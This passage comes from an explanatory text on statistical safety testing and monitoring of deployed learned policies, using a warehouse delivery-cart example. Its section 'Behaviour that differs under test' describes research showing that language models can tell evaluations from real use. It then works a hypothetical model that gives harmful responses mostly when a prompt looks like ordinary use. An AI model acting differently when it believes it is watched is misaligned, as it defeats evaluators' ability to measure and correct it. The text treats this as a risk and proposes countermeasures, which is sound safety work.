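Operators have to choose ε and the range of future mixes from experience, because no test can supply them. They could, for example, use the largest change between any two months in the past three years. Guessing too low can be dangerous. In the DEPLOY-RL simulations, a 30% change in conditions more than quadrupled the unsafe share of deployed policies. Formal proofs also depend on the conditions assumed in their model.

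### Simulator error

Simulated runs cannot measure the gap between the simulator's violation rate and the real one. Training in the same simulator can widen the gap by rewarding behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

A small number of real runs, each recreated in simulation, can measure the gap between simulated and real results. In the earlier cart example, 5,000 simulated deliveries gave an estimate of 3%, and 200 pairs of real and simulated runs raised it to 4%. The safety test still needs an upper bound on that estimate.

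Badithela and colleagues describe a method that bounds the simulated rate and the correction separately, then adds the two bounds. The error allowance has to cover both, and they suggest assigning about 90% of it to the correction, which rests on far fewer runs. MetaFine, a 2026 framework for testing robots on fine manipulation, uses the same split and reconstructs its simulated scenes from images of real ones.

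With δ at 10%, the cart operators would use 9% for the correction and 1% for the simulated rate. The result depends on whether the simulator goes wrong in the same runs as reality:

| Evidence | Upper bound on the real rate |
|---|---|
| Pairs mostly agree: 6 violations in both, 3 only in reality, 1 only in simulation | 5.9% |
| Pairs never agree: 9 violations only in reality, 7 only in simulation | 7.2% |
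| The 200 real runs alone | 6.4% |

These figures use normal approximations, while the published methods use a betting bound that is valid for any number of runs. The simulator has the same average error in the first two rows, but it is useful only in the first, and in the second the operators would do better without it. Badithela and colleagues offer a hedge that assigns three quarters of the allowance to the combined bound and one quarter to a bound from the real runs alone.

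The paired runs also have to be a random sample of the conditions in use. If engineers choose 200 easy deliveries because they are quick to set up, the correction applies only to easy deliveries.

Simulation saves few real runs when a policy has almost no violations. The remaining danger is that some runs are clean in simulation but would involve a close pass in reality. Showing that such mismatches occur at a rate of at most 5% takes about 45 pairs of simulated and real runs without a mismatch, and 45 clean real runs would have been enough to approve the carts without simulation.

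Some teams now test policies in learned simulators called world models, which generate a video of what the robot would do instead of calculating the physics. Wan and colleagues warn that such a video can show a task succeeding where the real robot would have failed. In one system they describe, people rate each video for success and realism, and a second model learns to copy their ratings. But without a real run for comparison, raters can only judge whether the video looks plausible, which is weak evidence that the real robot would succeed.

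### Harm that the cost leaves out

A learned cost model, like the one in HC-RLHF, can wrongly score harmful behaviour as safe. An accurate cost can still miss harm that appears only after the run has ended. Suppose the new carts keep their distance from everyone but pass so often that people start walking through the forklift lane to avoid them. The cost recorded for each delivery would not include the resulting injuries in the forklift lane.

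*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents THEIA, an algorithm meant to include delayed harm in the safety test. It is for classifiers whose predictions influence decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. It needs records from an earlier classifier that include each person's features, the prediction, and a later measurement of how they fared.

THEIA reweights these records by importance sampling to estimate how people would have fared under a new classifier. Each person receives only one prediction, so the weights don't multiply over many steps. The rest follows the four-step check, using the later measurement as the cost.

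Weber and colleagues tested it on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted who would find a full-time job, on the assumption that the prediction might affect who receives financial aid. Each of two racial groups had its own constraint, with δ set to 10%, requiring that the group's average outcome be no worse than under the old classifier.

In 500 trials, every classifier that THEIA returned met both constraints. The other methods included ordinary logistic regression and three that enforce standard definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of positive predictions. Their classifiers broke at least one constraint. A classifier can therefore pass a valid test of fairness in its predictions and still leave one group worse off. However, THEIA had an advantage in this comparison because only it used the outcome data.

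With little data, the guarantee made THEIA's classifiers slightly less accurate than the others, at about 90%, but the difference disappeared as the data grew. THEIA also sometimes refused to return a classifier. It returned one 90% of the time once it had an eighth of the available records, but less often when predictions had little effect on the outcomes, because that effect was hard to separate from noise.

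Weber and colleagues simulated the foster-care outcomes with a formula that combined the prediction with random noise that differed by race. The experiment shows that the method can control a measured delayed effect, but not how large such effects are in foster care. The constraint also compares the new classifier with the old one's average outcome in the records, which the test treats as exact although it too is an estimate.

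Collecting the outcomes is hard in practice, because somebody has to decide in advance which later harms to record and then wait to see whether they occur. An easier safeguard is to have people review a random sample of the runs that the cost measure scored as clean. If they review 100 such runs and find no harm, then with 90% confidence at most 2.3% of the clean runs were harmful. Reviewers can find only harm that is visible in the recording, so they would miss the harm to the people in the forklift lane.

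### Behaviour that differs under test

The check assumes that a policy behaves in test runs as it would in use under the same conditions. That assumption can fail by accident. For example, if staff in yellow vests supervise every trial of the carts, a controller that steers by camera may react differently in use, when no one is wearing a vest.

A language model may be able to recognise when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

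The result shows that models can distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, but it doesn't show that they behave differently as a result. If a model does behave differently, the test won't measure its rate of harmful responses in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to 8% of prompts that look like ordinary use and 0.1% of prompts that look like tests, and that it identifies 90% of test prompts as tests. Its measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 0.9%. It has a 67% chance of giving 45 harmless responses in a row, compared with 2% if it treated every prompt as ordinary use.

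Reweighting cannot correct this, because it requires test runs from every kind of condition that occurs in use. If the model detects every test, no test run shows how it behaves in use. A larger test of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.9%. Evaluators can reduce the problem by drawing test prompts from records of real use, and they can compare the harm rate in the test with the rate in a closely supervised first period of deployment. A clear difference shows that the test did not represent use, whatever the reason.

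### Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal

A pass should therefore come with a written statement of where it applies. For the safer cart controller, with rates of 2% in the aisles and 10% in the bay, the statement would specify the exact version of the controller, the building, the cameras used to score the runs, and a bay share of at most 20%. It would also have an end date, because some changes are too gradual to notice and some harms take months to appear.

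The operators can watch many of these conditions directly. They know each day's share of bay deliveries without waiting for a close pass, so they can act before the violation rate rises. They also need to monitor violations, since a problem may have a cause that nobody thought to list.

The betting test works for this too, with the bets reversed. The imaginary gambler now bets that the mean cost is above the limit:

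new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (Y − τ))

With a stake λ of 0.6 and a limit of 5%, each violation (Y = 1) multiplies the capital by 1.57 and each clean run multiplies it by 0.97. If the controller stays within the limit, the capital has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. If the violation rate is 7.6%, the capital typically reaches 10 after about 375 deliveries, which the warehouse completes in less than a day.

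A single bet becomes slow to react if it runs for months, because a long safe period shrinks the capital almost to nothing. The operators can start a new bet every Monday and raise the alarm threshold to 520, which keeps the chance of a false alarm within 10% for a year. If the rate were 7.6% at the start of a week, the alarm would then typically go off after about 1,000 deliveries, or two days.

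The operators should decide what each departure will lead to before the policy goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to explain an alarm away:

| Departure | Response |
|---|---|
| The bay's share is above 20% for a week | Use the baseline in the bay until a test covers the new mix |
| The betting alarm goes off | Return all deliveries to the baseline |
| A cart touches a person | Stop the carts and investigate |
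| Someone changes the controller or the cameras | Treat the result as a new policy or a new measure, and test again |
| The end date arrives | Renew the pass only with recent data |

The rule should name a person who can withdraw the policy without asking for approval. The old controller has to stay in working order for as long as the new policy depends on it as a fallback. If the old controller is also above the limit, the rule should name a different fallback.

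Operators will sometimes withdraw a good policy because of a false alarm, which does the same harm as wrongly rejecting it before deployment. They can reduce that harm by keeping a retest ready to run. The retest needs fresh data from the conditions that caused the alarm, because the original pass is no longer evidence that the policy is safe under those conditions.
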